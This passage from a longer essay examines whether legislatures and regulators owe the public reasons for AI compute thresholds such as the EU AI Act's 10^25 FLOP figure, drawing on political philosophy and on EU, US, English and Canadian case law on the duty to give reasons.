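Pettit has defended giving independent bodies, such as electoral commissions, some decisions that elected politicians would be tempted to make in their own interest. An independent expert panel could therefore set compute thresholds without dominating anyone, provided that people could challenge its decisions.

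Henry Richardson is more worried about such bodies. In *Democratic Autonomy* (2002), he argues that agencies help decide ends as well as means, because legislatures set vague and conflicting goals and an agency has to work out what they amount to. This challenges a common defence of agencies, that the legislature chooses the ends and the experts merely find the means. When the Commission reviews the threshold in the AI Act, for example, it has to decide how many harmless models to burden for each dangerous one it catches. Technical knowledge can't settle that question, because it is about ends.

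Richardson's remedy is for citizens to take part in reasoning about ends before the policy is decided, so a statement published afterward comes too late. By this standard, the EU did better with the 10^23 figure in the guidelines, which went through a public consultation, than with the 10^25 figure, which came out of closed negotiations.

### Authority that people can check

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Pettit's idea of freedom. He doubts that anyone could eliminate the possibility of domination, or should want to. He prefers to separate three values that he thinks Pettit's idea conflates: protection from wrongful interference, equal standing between people, and a community's control over its shared life.

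Lazar writes about AI systems that make decisions about people, but his argument concerns governing in general, which he defines as settling, implementing and enforcing an institution's norms. A body that sets thresholds at least settles norms. He asks what such power is for, how its holders use it, and who they are. A good answer to the first question doesn't settle the other two, because a body could choose an excellent threshold while breaking its own rules, or without any right to choose one.

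Lazar derives a publicity requirement from this. The people who authorise power must be able to determine that its holders have proper authority and use it legitimately. He imagines a town that deputises 100 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random, in secret, and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. A genuine constable's order would give you some reason to obey, but you can't tell whether this man is one. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables authority.

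*Political Authority and Expertise* quotes a slogan that similarly links authority to accountability: "No preemptive reasons without the standing to hold accountable." A pre-emptive reason replaces a person's own judgement. A developer that thinks 10^26 would be a better threshold must still comply with one set at 10^25. On this view, the legislature can require this only if someone can hold the legislature accountable.

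The litter case supports a duty to show who holds power more strongly than a duty to explain why they hold it. The town could fix the problem by issuing badges, without explaining why it wanted litter constables. To argue that reasons are also owed, Lazar relies on the limits that legitimate power must respect, such as using no more power than the aim requires and treating like cases alike. Nobody can tell whether a body has stayed within those limits without knowing how it decided.

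Some philosophers deny that legitimacy has to be visible. They argue that a government might have the right to rule even if people of ordinary ability cannot know it. Lazar's best answer is that people who cannot tell whether the powerful treat them as equals do not really have equal relations with them. This is plausible when a state hides everything, but less plausible when a law otherwise debated in public leaves a single number unexplained, because people then have plenty of other evidence about how their rulers treat them.

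### Who receives the reasons, and how full they must be

These differences matter for a company such as OpenAI, which is subject to the AI Act but doesn't belong to the EU's political community. Lazar thinks a governing body owes explanations primarily to that community, but also to anyone whose freedom it restricts. For Mashaw and Forst, the company's staff and owners are owed reasons simply because they are persons. Forst's view also covers people whose countries had no say in the Act but whose lives the models will affect.

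Lazar's priority has a surprising result when a body imposes a well-justified threshold without the authority to do so. He would say that the developers above the threshold may have no valid complaint, since they ought to take the precautions anyway. Everyone else has a valid complaint, because the body made a decision that belonged to all of them. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) reads him as concerned with whether the community can judge a system's legitimacy, not with whether individuals understand their own results.

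The writers also set different standards for what an explanation must contain. Mashaw's is fairly low, since it requires only that people who disagree with a decision can still recognise it as a plausible attempt to serve a common purpose. Recital 111 of the AI Act, which explains why the law uses compute, arguably meets that standard. Forst's is much higher, since the reasons must justify the rule to the people it disadvantages. Pettit asks for enough explanation to base a challenge on, and Richardson would want the conflict between ends stated openly before anyone settled it.

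Lazar's standard requires a body to explain enough for a "reasonably competent" citizen to judge whether it acted legitimately and with authority. Citizens must make some effort, and the body doesn't have to write a separate explanation for each of them. Nor does it have to explain every decision unprompted, as long as it could if people asked, and it may sometimes explain its general system for making decisions instead. For a compute threshold, that might mean publishing the method for choosing and revising the number, with the evidence and the date of the next review.

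These standards all require a body to be candid about how it chose its threshold. If it had good grounds for a range and then picked a round number within it, its statement should say so. None of the standards requires it to prove that 10^25 is better than 1.1 × 10^25.

### Publishing reasons and Rawls's "public reason"

The philosopher John Rawls made the phrase "public reason" famous in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that citizens of a free society, who hold different religions and philosophies, should settle constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice using considerations that others could reasonably be expected to accept despite those differences. His main concern was what kind of reason counts, and he did not use the phrase to mean the publication of reasons.

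A body can publish its reasons without satisfying public reason, and the reverse is also possible. If a legislature announced that it had taken the 10^25 threshold from a sacred text, it would have published its reason but violated public reason. An agency that chose the threshold on good evidence about risk would have used the right kind of reason, even if it kept the memo explaining its choice secret.

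Public reason lends some support to a duty to publish, because Rawls thought that officials should be ready to explain their votes on fundamental questions to other citizens. But he applied this requirement most strictly to those questions, and a compute threshold looks more like ordinary regulation. Forst's two tests are closer to public reason than to a duty to publish, since they too concern the quality of a reason.

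### Article 296 and general measures

EU law comes close to putting the general duty into practice. Article 296 of the EU Treaty requires reasons for all legal acts, including general ones. Mashaw, writing about the article's predecessor, saw this as a sign that reasons must do more than help people fight lawsuits. The duty covers general acts even though private parties often cannot challenge them in court and nobody has an individual right of defence against them.

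The duty's history supports him. Mendes's *Constitutive Powers and Justification* traces it to the European Coal and Steel Community, the EU's forerunner in the 1950s, which was required by its treaty to publish the reasons for its actions. Paul Reuter, an early commentator, wrote that the Community should be a "glass house". Its executive, the High Authority, was suspected of technocracy and needed governments and industries to cooperate with a power new to them. In 1960 Advocate General Lagrange, an adviser to the Court of Justice, described the duty as a guarantee against arbitrary action that worked by letting the public understand and investigate what the executive did.

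The judges narrowed the role of the duty over time. They usually say it exists so that the persons concerned can learn the reasons for a measure and the Court can review it. The statement of reasons must show the institution's reasoning clearly, but it doesn't have to cover every relevant point of fact and law. The detail required depends on the context and the kind of act. If a general measure makes its essential objective clear, the Court doesn't require specific reasons for each technical choice. A cut-off of 10^25 looks like such a choice, so recital 111 is probably enough in law even though the number doesn't appear in it.

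EU law requires reasons for both general rules and individual decisions, but its courts require fuller reasons when a decision concerns a named party. In 2021 the Court annulled a decision of the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, as it applied to one German bank. The decision set banks' contributions to a common fund for 2017, and its statement of reasons was inadequate, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Commission v Landesbank Baden-Württemberg and Single Resolution Board* (2021). If the Commission designated one company's model as a systemic risk, the company could probably expect a fuller explanation than the public has had for the 10^25 threshold. Common-law systems distinguish more sharply between general rules and individual decisions.

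### The bond-purchase cases

The European Central Bank (ECB), which manages the euro, became the subject of a constitutional dispute over how much an expert body must explain to everyone. In 2015, with inflation well below its target of just under 2 percent, the ECB decided to buy government bonds from investors on a large scale. Like a compute threshold, this was a technical decision of general application. Mendes says monetary policy affects almost every household and business, though only indirectly.

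The bank did publish reasons. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Heinrich Weiss and Others v Bundesregierung and Others* (2018) quotes several of its recitals. In them, the bank says it needed to act because earlier measures had done less than it expected, inflation was drifting towards historic lows, and falling oil prices might feed into wages. It says it chose government bonds because interest rates could go no lower and purchases of private assets had not been enough. Another recital puts total purchases under this and two related programmes at €60 billion a month. That recital gives no reason for preferring 60 to 50 or 70. As with 10^25, the public got reasons for acting and for the choice of instrument, but not for the number.

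Several groups of German claimants, including Heinrich Weiss and the politician Peter Gauweiler, challenged the programme before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which referred questions to the Court of Justice. In December 2018 the Court of Justice upheld the programme as within the ECB's mandate (press release, *Judgment in Case C-493/17 Heinrich Weiss and Others*, 2018). The Court repeated its usual formula on the duty to give reasons. It also held that, in weighing the matter, the bank had only to use its economic expertise carefully and accurately. Van der Sluis (2019) saw the judgment as a further sign that the Court was unwilling to review the bank strictly. Mendes goes further and calls the outcome a blanket authorisation.

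The German court normally accepts the Court of Justice's reading of EU law. But in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020), it held that the Court of Justice exceeds its mandate if it interprets the Treaties in a way that is "not comprehensible". The German court then reviewed the bond programme itself, as Egidy (2021) describes in *Proportionality and procedure of monetary policy making*. It faulted the ECB for neither balancing the relevant interests nor stating its reasons. The judges thought the bank should have weighed its inflation target against the programme's effects on public debt, savings, pensions, house prices and the survival of failing companies. They barred Germany's central bank from taking part unless the ECB showed within three months, in a new and comprehensible decision, that those effects were not disproportionate.

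Both courts therefore accepted that the ECB owed reasons for a general measure, but they disagreed about what those reasons had to include. The Court of Justice required only a statement of the objective and an expert assessment of how the programme would serve it. The German court also wanted an account of the burdens the programme placed on people as a side effect. Applied to the AI Act, the German court's approach would require the legislature to explain what burdens the 10^25 threshold places on developers just above it and what risk it leaves for people exposed to models just below it.

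That comparison has limits. The German judges were enforcing the boundary between monetary policy, which belongs to the EU, and economic policy, which belongs mostly to its member states, and the 10^25 threshold raises no similar question. Egidy, as Mendes reports, also criticizes the judges' method, arguing that a technique for protecting individual rights works poorly for choosing between public interests that are hard to define. The public interests involved in setting a compute threshold are no easier to define.

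According to Mendes, the ECB could meet the court's demand just by collecting information, some of it already public, and passing it to the German government and parliament. By August 2020 the president of Germany's central bank considered the court's requirements met. The judgment had no lasting effect on monetary policy, and its critics asked why the judges had risked a constitutional crisis for so little. Mendes agrees that judicial control of the bank's choices had failed, but she sees some value in the judges' decision to send the question back to institutions that answer to voters.

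### Statements that inform nobody

The anticlimax lends some support to a practical objection. A body can satisfy a duty to publish reasons with boilerplate from which nobody learns anything. One of the ECB's recitals called the bond programme "a proportionate measure", but the German court found no weighing behind that conclusion. Mendes acknowledges that lawyers often dismiss the EU duty as routine, and that courts hardly ever annul an act for breaching it.

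Defenders can reply that boilerplate doesn't satisfy the duty as they understand it. Lazar defines an explanation as information that lets its audience reach a justified understanding, and adds that the mere feeling of understanding isn't enough. Mendes wants a statement of reasons to show which groups gain and which lose. A text can fail either standard. An explanation that would fit a threshold ten times larger equally well doesn't explain the number chosen.

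Courts can raise the standard too. American agencies need only attach a "concise general statement" to a new rule, and for two decades this requirement had little effect. Mashaw describes a 1968 car safety case in which a federal appeals court warned against reading the phrase too literally. The judges wanted to see which major policy issues had come up and why the agency responded to them as it did. Courts now routinely send rules back because the explanation leaves out something important. Mashaw concedes that this may seriously impede regulation.

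Even a thin statement of reasons can be useful later. Recital 111 commits the EU to a threshold that tracks the most advanced models and changes with the technology. Critics who call 10^25 out of date can quote the legislature's own standard, which they couldn't do if the Act had contained only the number. This helps them argue that the threshold should change, but it doesn't help them argue for a particular new one.

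### A duty with no one to enforce it

The other objection is that there may be nobody who can enforce a duty owed to everyone. To challenge a general EU measure directly, a private person usually has to show that it affects her differently from other people, a test the Court of Justice laid down in 1963. Mashaw points out that this tends to shut out the people a rule is meant to protect. In 1998 the Court turned away a challenge by Greenpeace and local residents to EU funding for power stations in the Canary Islands, because the project affected them only as it affected the general public. American rules on who may sue have a similar effect.

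AI thresholds are harder for the public to challenge in court than for developers. A developer fined by the Commission can argue in court that the rule behind the fine is invalid, but someone who fears a model just below the threshold has no fine to contest. EU governments, the Parliament and the Council can sue without showing that the rule especially affects them, but the Parliament and the Council adopted the 10^25 threshold themselves.

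Mashaw answers that courts are only one way to uphold a right. He distinguishes "hard law" rights, which judges enforce, from "soft law" rights, which institutions promote through codes of conduct, auditors and ombudsmen. Any EU resident can complain to the European Ombudsman about poor administration by the Commission, and the Ombudsman can investigate and criticise the Commission but cannot compel it to act. Mendes similarly doubts that judges should enforce the wider duty to explain, which she sees as supporting political accountability.

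How good this answer is depends on which version of the view it defends. For Mashaw, unexplained power wrongs people whether or not they can sue, so officials still have a duty to give reasons when enforcement is weak, even if they sometimes get away with breaching it. Weak enforcement is a bigger problem for Pettit's version, which requires a forum that will hear objections and can act on them. If a body must publish its reasons but can ignore every reply, its subjects are still at its mercy, although they know more about its reasoning.

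The German litigation shows that ordinary citizens can sometimes challenge a general measure in court indirectly. They complained partly that their own government and parliament had failed to act against the ECB, and their case depended on national constitutional law that many countries lack. If the Commission had to report yearly, as California's Department of Technology does, the public would get reasons for keeping the 10^25 threshold without anyone having to bring and win a case.

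## The view that only people singled out by a decision are owed reasons

Many lawyers would expect the European Commission to explain itself to a company whose model it had designated as a systemic risk, but would deny that the EU owes the public an explanation for setting its threshold at 10^25. They see the duty to give reasons as a protection for people singled out by an official decision, and a general rule singles out no one. English law and American constitutional law come close to this view, while Article 296 of the EU Treaty departs from it.

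### Why the duty might stop at individuals

The British Home Secretary used to decide how long a convicted murderer had to stay in prison before the Parole Board could consider releasing him. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, required the minister to tell prisoners his reasons. Lord Mustill wrote that a prisoner who knew only his offence and the length of his term had virtually no means of finding out whether the decision had gone wrong. In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent*, a later UK Supreme Court judgment, Lord Carnwath (2017) treats this as a main justification for the duty to give reasons, since the right to challenge a decision in court would be worth little without them.

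The minister may have made a mistake about the prisoner himself, such as his part in the killing, and the prisoner is well placed to spot it. Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, called facts of this kind adjudicative facts and contrasted them with legislative facts, the general facts on which officials base a policy. Zoldan (2023) explains in *Due Process and the Right to an Individualized Hearing* that people usually know more than anyone else about their own affairs but have no such advantage with general facts. A developer knows how much compute it used but, by Davis's reasoning, has no special insight into how danger rises with compute across the industry.

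The prisoner is also alone, and no politician needs his support. A rule that burdens many people gives them a shared reason to organise, vote and press for repeal. Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court argued in 1949 that applying rules generally is therefore a safeguard in itself, since officials who can pick a few people to bear a burden escape the political retribution they would face for imposing it on everyone.

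A duty to give reasons to everyone affected would also burden governments. They make a vast number of general choices, from the width of a parking space to the date on which the tax year begins, and most could have been slightly different. If everyone affected had a claim to reasons for each choice, officials would spend much of their time explaining, and opponents of a policy could delay it by attacking the explanation. Politicians will still explain many of their rules because they want votes, but on this view nobody has a right to those explanations.

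### Two tax cases from Denver

American courts use two Supreme Court cases about property taxes in Denver to distinguish individual decisions from general rules. In the first, the city had paved some streets and planned to charge the owners of adjoining land. It promised to hear written complaints before fixing the charges. A group of owners filed eleven objections, but the city council then met without telling them and approved the charges. The council recorded that nobody had objected to how the cost was divided, although the third objection challenged it.

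Justice Moody (1908), in *Londoner v. City and County of Denver*, held for the majority that the charges were void because the owners should have had a chance to support their objections with argument, "however brief", and with evidence if necessary. But the right applied only to the last stage. The city could order the paving and draw the boundaries of the district without hearing anyone, because neither step settled what any owner would pay. Moody also limited the right to cases where a legislature had left the tax to a subordinate body "instead of fixing the tax itself".

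Seven years later, in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization*, a property owner complained that state officials had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent without first giving the owner a hearing. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had dissented in the paving case, wrote the opinion rejecting the claim. In the passages Zoldan quotes, Holmes reasoned that a general rule may damage people's property "sometimes to the point of ruin" without giving them a chance to be heard. They are protected by their power, "immediate or remote", over those who make the rule, and individual argument must have some limit "if government is to go on". Holmes distinguished the paving case because it concerned a small number of people, each affected on individual grounds.

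Holmes's argument applies even if an AI threshold affects people's rights, so long as those people have some political power over whoever set it. He didn't claim that general rules leave rights unaffected.

Both cases were about hearings, and in American law a right to a hearing often includes a right to reasons. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), for example, the Supreme Court required officials to hold a hearing before they stopped someone's welfare payments, and to state the reasons for their decision. But hearing every property owner in Denver might have taken years, whereas writing a statement of reasons for a whole city takes about as much work as writing one for a single taxpayer. Holmes's practical objection is therefore much weaker against a duty to publish reasons.

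Congress later created such a duty for most federal agencies through the Administrative Procedure Act, although Bain (1978), in *Informal Rulemaking*, reads *Bi-Metallic* to mean that the Constitution puts no procedural limits on general rules. Under the Act, the public can get more explanation of a general rule than of an individual decision. Zoldan describes a dispute over a ban on importing trophies from elephants killed for sport. Because the ban covered all such imports and named no hunters, the court held that the agency should have invited public comment first.

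Bain, a lawyer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity producer, blamed regulation for the growing wait for a permit to build a nuclear plant, which rose from an average of 9 months in 1963–64 to 41 months in 1977. He had an interest in the matter, and those permits were individual decisions that involved much heavier procedures than a written explanation. He wanted the industry to make more use of informal rulemaking, which includes a public statement of reasons and which he thought was quicker and more flexible.

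### England and Canada

Officials in England and Australia have no general common-law duty to give reasons, according to Cane (2015) in *Records, Reasons and Rationality in Judicial Control of Administrative Power*. When English judges do impose one, they treat it as part of a fair hearing. Giving reasons lets the person affected see whether she has grounds for a challenge, and it treats her with respect. English and Australian courts developed these principles in disputes about individual decisions and have always exercised only "very light judicial control" over rule-making.

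Cane relates this to how each country distributes power. England concentrates power and relies on holding those who have it accountable, while the United States spreads it among institutions that check one another. Judges who expect ministers to answer to Parliament have less reason to demand an explanation themselves.

An English case from 1972, *Bates v Lord Hailsham*, shows how far the exemption goes. A committee was about to change how solicitors charged for property work, and a solicitor named Bates wanted it to consult his association first. Mr Justice Megarry refused to intervene. He accepted that officials generally have a duty to act fairly, but held that the duty doesn't cover making legislation, even when Parliament has handed the job to someone else.

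The Supreme Court of Canada gave a fuller defence of unexplained rules in *Catalyst Paper Corp. v. North Cowichan* (2012). Catalyst owned a paper mill on Vancouver Island, where the district council taxed major industry at about 20 times the rate for homes. The company argued that the by-law was unreasonable and that the council should have given formal reasons for it. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for a unanimous court, rejected both arguments. She thought that anyone who expected councillors to write a coherent set of reasons together just after a heated debate misunderstood democratic politics. People could work out the reasons, she said, from the debate and the council's policy statements.

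This is a serious point about voting. Councillors may support the same tax for different reasons, leaving the council as a body with no single reason to report. One legislator may vote for a 10^26 threshold because it matches the figure used elsewhere, another because it spares local start-ups, and a third because her party supports the bill. A statement that gave any one of these as the legislature's reason would be partly false.

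But McLachlin held that a court could still strike down a by-law that no reasonable council would have passed. It was fairly clear why North Cowichan taxed the mill so heavily. The council accepted that industrial rates were high and was trying to lower them gradually, because a sudden shift would have raised the bills of long-standing residents on fixed incomes. The private talks that produced the EU's 10^25 threshold left no comparable public record, so nobody can deduce the reasons for it in the way McLachlin described.

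### The campaign group in Dover

In June 2013 the planning committee of Dover District Council considered a plan to build 521 homes and a retirement village in a protected valley. The council's planning officers had advised it to allow only 365 of the homes, which would spare the most exposed land. Its economic advisers thought the smaller scheme would still make money, but the developer's consultants disagreed. The committee approved all 521. When the council issued the permission in 2015, the notice ran to more than 50 pages and listed 183 conditions but contained no statement of reasons.

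CPRE Kent, a countryside campaign group, went to court and won, even though the council had not made any decision about the group. The Court of Appeal cancelled the planning permission in 2016, and the Supreme Court upheld that order a year later.

Regulations on projects with significant environmental effects required the council to publish its main reasons. The council admitted that it had not done so and argued only about the remedy. Carnwath therefore called it "strictly unnecessary" to decide whether the common law would also have required reasons, and his answer carries less authority than the rest of the judgment.

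He answered that it would have. The proposal had caused widespread public controversy, it departed from an important policy on protecting landscapes, and the committee had disagreed with its own officers. The disagreement mattered because a committee that follows its officers' advice can usually be assumed to share the reasoning in their public report. Here the officers had warned that planting trees to screen the houses would be largely ineffective, but committee members spoke of "effective screening", and nobody could tell from the papers why they thought so.

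Carnwath relied on a principle that went beyond protecting individuals, that justice should be seen to be done, and extended it from courts to planning committees. *Doody* was about fairness between the state and one citizen, but many people may have a legitimate interest in whether a planning decision is lawful.

The Dover committee and the North Cowichan council were both made up of local politicians who had debated in public. McLachlin was willing to find a council's reasons in its debates. Carnwath had minutes recording the views of three committee members, but would not assume that the majority shared them. One explanation is that the Canadian council had passed a general tax by-law, while the English committee had decided what one developer could do on one site.

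The Dover judgment therefore doesn't establish a duty to explain general rules, but it does show that someone can be entitled to reasons for a decision that isn't about her. Until 2003, English councils had to explain why they refused planning permission but not why they granted it. This fitted the narrow view, because an applicant could appeal and an unhappy neighbour could not. One judge later explained that people who had taken part in the process increasingly resented never learning why they had lost. From 2003, councils had to summarise their reasons for granting permission too. The government abolished that requirement in 2013, calling it burdensome and pointing out that officers' reports were usually more informative.

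Carnwath addresses the question of why the duty to give reasons should be limited at all if reasons matter to the public, a criticism he credits to the legal scholar Joanna Bell. He replies that courts should respect ministers' choices about which decisions need a formal statement, and should fill the gaps only where the case for doing so is particularly strong. That is a reason for courts to show restraint, but not a reason for a legislature or regulator to explain only as much as the courts require.

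The factors in the Dover case could easily arise with an AI threshold. Suppose the Commission raised the EU threshold to 10^26 against the advice of the Act's Scientific Panel. The public couldn't infer the Commission's reasons from the panel's advice, and the change would concern far more people than a housing estate in Kent does.

### The companies above the threshold

There is a strong case that a compute threshold affects someone's rights. Developers above the EU threshold have legal duties that others lack, and the Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A defender of the narrow view will reply that the threshold decides nothing about a particular developer until somebody applies it to a model.

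That reply gets weaker as the number of developers falls. Zoldan cites *Harris v. Riverside* (1990), in which a county changed its zoning plan knowing that the change would block one man's intended use of his land. A federal appeals court held that he was entitled to an individual hearing. The Supreme Court of Canada reached a similar conclusion in *Homex Realty v. Village of Wyoming* (1980), about a by-law that a village had aimed at one developer's land. Both courts gave more weight to whom the decision was meant to affect than to its form.

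The US Environmental Protection Agency once proposed limits on air pollution that in practice applied to only one copper company, Anaconda. An appeals court held in 1973 that this did not by itself entitle the company to a trial-type hearing, because many other people had an interest in the air.

EU judges ask whether the affected group was closed when the institution acted. In *International Fruit Company* (1971), a Commission regulation on apple imports dealt with licence applications that importers had already submitted. No one else could join the group, so the Court of Justice treated the regulation as a bundle of individual decisions. The 10^25 threshold applies to an open group. Officials may have had GPT-4 and Gemini in mind, but any developer can join the group by training a large enough model, and by 2026 tens of models were on course to reach the threshold. If the law had covered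 only models that already existed in December 2023, GPT-4's developer would have had a good argument that the EU had singled it out.

AI developers also differ from the Denver landowners in their political position. Both groups are small, but the landowners had little prospect of support from the rest of the city, while the developers are rich and well organised. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. If he is right, the companies can protect their interests better than the public can. If courts should help people the political process neglects, those living with the risk may have the stronger claim.

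Davis's distinction doesn't fit AI perfectly either. He assumed officials know at least as much about general facts as the parties do, but a company that has trained several frontier models may know more than any regulator about how capability grows with compute. The public knows less than either of them, so it depends most on a published explanation.

### Designating a single model

The EU system comes closest to *Londoner* in the procedure under Article 52 of the AI Act. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute condition or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model keeps its classification.

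The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the number of parameters, the training data, results on capability tests, and how many businesses use the model. Six months after a designation, the developer may ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons. If the Commission maintains the designation, the developer can ask again after another six months.

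Both sides of the dispute can agree that the developer deserves an explanation here. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to be heard before officials take an individual measure that would adversely affect them, and it requires officials to give reasons for their decisions. The AI Act also gives developers procedural rights taken from the EU's product-safety rules, under which authorities must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally allow at least ten working days for a response.

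The Commission owes these reasons to the developer. The treaties require it to notify the addressee of an individual decision, but not to publish the decision, and Article 52 requires only a public list of models with systemic risk. The public could therefore find out which model the Commission had designated without ever learning why.

A decision in the developer's favour raises a harder problem. Suppose the Commission accepts that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses no systemic risk, and releases its developer from the extra duties. The developer has no complaint, and on the narrow view no one else is owed reasons either, because the decision went against nobody. Yet officials have removed safeguards from a model that the law presumed to need them. Neighbours in England were in the same position before 2003, when councils had to give reasons for refusing planning permission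 but not for granting it. If the Commission had also overruled a warning from the Scientific Panel, its decision would very closely resemble the one in the Dover case.

### People exposed to the risk

Someone might suffer if a model just below the threshold helped criminals attack a hospital's computers, though no official has decided anything about her. Whether the threshold affects her rights depends partly on whether people have a right not to be put at risk, as well as a right not to be harmed.

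Philosophers disagree about this. Most people would say that a man who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger wrongs her, even if the chamber is empty and she never finds out. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek tries to explain why in *Imposing Risk* (2017). He argues that imposing a risk on someone reduces her autonomy by taking away safe options, just as a hidden trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely even if nobody steps in it. He concludes that people have a right against such risks.

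Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, denies that risk is in itself a harm. Sceptics can point out that the stranger was never going to be shot, because there was no bullet in the chamber. "One in six" describes what the man knew, and it is hard to see how a fact about his knowledge could set back her interests. Sceptics can still condemn him as reckless without saying that she had a right against the risk as such.

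A right against every risk would also forbid almost everything, since driving to work puts pedestrians in slight danger. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Pedestrians, for example, benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and most of them sometimes travel by car. Applying Hansson's condition to AI requires an account of who benefits, who bears the danger and why the exchange is fair, which a threshold-setting body is well placed to give.

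Even if people have a right not to be put at risk, they may not hold that right against the body that sets the threshold. The developer creates the risk, while a legislature that chooses a threshold of 10^26 over 10^25 only declines to add protection. Many philosophers think failing to protect someone is less serious than endangering them.

European human-rights law narrows that gap. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people, two years after experts warned the authorities about the danger. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that the state had violated the right to life. The judges said that governments must regulate dangerous activities, and stressed the public's right to information about them.

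The same court dealt with something closer to a threshold in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), a case brought by an association of older women and four of its members. The court found that Switzerland had breached the right to respect for private and family life, partly because it had not quantified its national limit on greenhouse gas emissions. It also said that governments should make the information relevant to setting climate rules available to the public. The four members' own claims failed because they couldn't show that climate change affected them intensely enough, but the association's claim succeeded. The court treated climate change as a special case, and the science behind it is much firmer than the science on the risk from an AI model of a given size. Still, the judgment shows that a court can connect a general numerical limit with people's rights without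 finding that anyone has been singled out.

The premise that a threshold affects no one's rights is therefore false for developers and disputable for everyone else. The narrow view can be held without this premise, but it then depends on Holmes's claim that people are protected by their power over those who make the rules.

### Power over the rule-makers

Holmes's claim is most convincing for an elected legislature. Californians who think 10^26 is too lax can campaign for a lower figure and vote against legislators who oppose it. Elections sometimes lead to the removal of thresholds. The reporting duty that President Biden imposed ended when his successor revoked it, though nobody could say that voters had judged the number itself.

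Elections are never about a single number, whether it is a tax rate or a compute threshold. Few people think a legislature must publish a formal justification for each tax rate, but taxpayers get a bill, so they can judge a tax by what it does to them. A compute threshold set too high may have no visible effect for years, until a model below it causes serious damage that voting the legislators out would not undo. Before then, voters have little to judge except the reasons for the threshold. A threshold set too low is easier to notice, at least for the companies that pay to comply.

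Voters can hold the EU's legislature to account less easily than California's. They elect the members of the European Parliament, and national ministers answer to voters at home, but the negotiators settled on 10^25 in private, so a voter who disliked the figure would struggle to know whom to blame. People outside the EU and California have no vote in either place, though the same models may endanger them.

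Political accountability is a good reason for courts not to strike down a legislature's threshold merely because it lacks a formal explanation. But accountability doesn't justify the legislature's silence, since voters need information to use their power well.

The argument holds only in part for a regulator acting under delegated authority. In *Bi-Metallic*, Denver's voters had fairly direct power over the State Board of Equalization, because under Colorado's constitution it consisted of the governor and other elected state officers. The case therefore does not clearly cover unelected regulators, even though the legislature had not raised the valuations itself.

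EU voters do not elect the Commission. The European Parliament approves it and can dismiss it only as a whole, which would be an extraordinary response to a bad threshold. Short of that, either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act that changes the threshold, or revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. But a veto doesn't help if the Commission leaves an outdated threshold unchanged, and parliaments may be reluctant to use one. Britain's House of Commons can reject much delegated legislation but last did so in 1979.

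These overseers also need to know why the regulator chose its number before they can decide whether to object, so the regulator can't be politically accountable without giving reasons at least to them. At most, the argument shows that the regulator doesn't have to explain itself separately to every citizen.

The argument fails for an unelected panel that sets a threshold itself. Voters can't remove the members, and if the panel is to be independent, politicians shouldn't be able to remove them for choosing an unpopular number. A panel that only advises, such as the EU's Scientific Panel, is different because whoever adopts its advice remains answerable. But if the Commission took the panel's figure on trust and referred all questions to the experts, Parliament could hold the Commission responsible for the decision, though the Commission couldn't explain why the figure was right.

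## The view that a cut-off may be chosen without a reason for the exact number

Even if the Commission referred every question about its threshold to a panel of experts, they might be able to justify a range of figures but not any one figure within it. Vermeule thinks officials are often in this position and needn't be ashamed of it. He bases his view that courts shouldn't demand a further reason on an argument about uncertainty.

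### When reasons run out

Vermeule starts from the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty. Someone who bets on a fair coin faces risk, because she knows the chance of heads is one half. Under uncertainty, nobody has good grounds for any probability. John Maynard Keynes's example was the price of copper twenty years ahead. You can always press an expert for a percentage, but Gersen and Vermeule (2016) point out in *Thin Rationality Review* that the answer varies a lot with how you ask.

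The argument then goes like this:

1. An official has to decide, because the law requires it or because any decision would be better than none.
2. The evidence supports more than one option and gives her no way to rank them.
3. She therefore has a second-order reason to take one of these options, but no first-order reason to take this one.
4. If a court demands a first-order reason, every option fails.
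5. The court should therefore accept the second-order reason as enough.

Gersen and Vermeule expect that if a court refuses to take the last step, the agency will either lose every time it tries to decide or, more likely, learn to invent first-order reasons. They also find that the US Supreme Court seldom refuses. Agencies lost only five of the 64 cases since the Court's 1982 term in which it ruled on whether a decision was arbitrary. They acknowledge that the cases that reach the Court may not be typical, and Vermeule's complaint is mostly about lower courts.

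An official in the dark could simply assume the worst. Vermeule replies that rationality doesn't require this. A pessimist takes the option whose worst outcome is least bad, an optimist takes the option whose best outcome is best, and decision theory permits either attitude or anything in between. In 1983 the Supreme Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission license power plants on the assumption that stored waste would never leak, which is about as optimistic as an assumption can be. (The Court did note that the agency's other assumptions were cautious.)

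Planning for the worst case may not settle where to set a compute threshold, because a high threshold might miss a model that helps someone start an epidemic, while a low one might delay a model that would have helped stop one.

### The lizard and the laboratory

In 1993 the US secretary of the interior proposed listing the flat-tailed horned lizard, which lives in the Sonoran Desert, as a threatened species. The department later withdrew the proposal, environmental groups persuaded a court to overturn the withdrawal, and the same thing happened again. According to Jotwell, the dispute had lasted 16 years by 2009.

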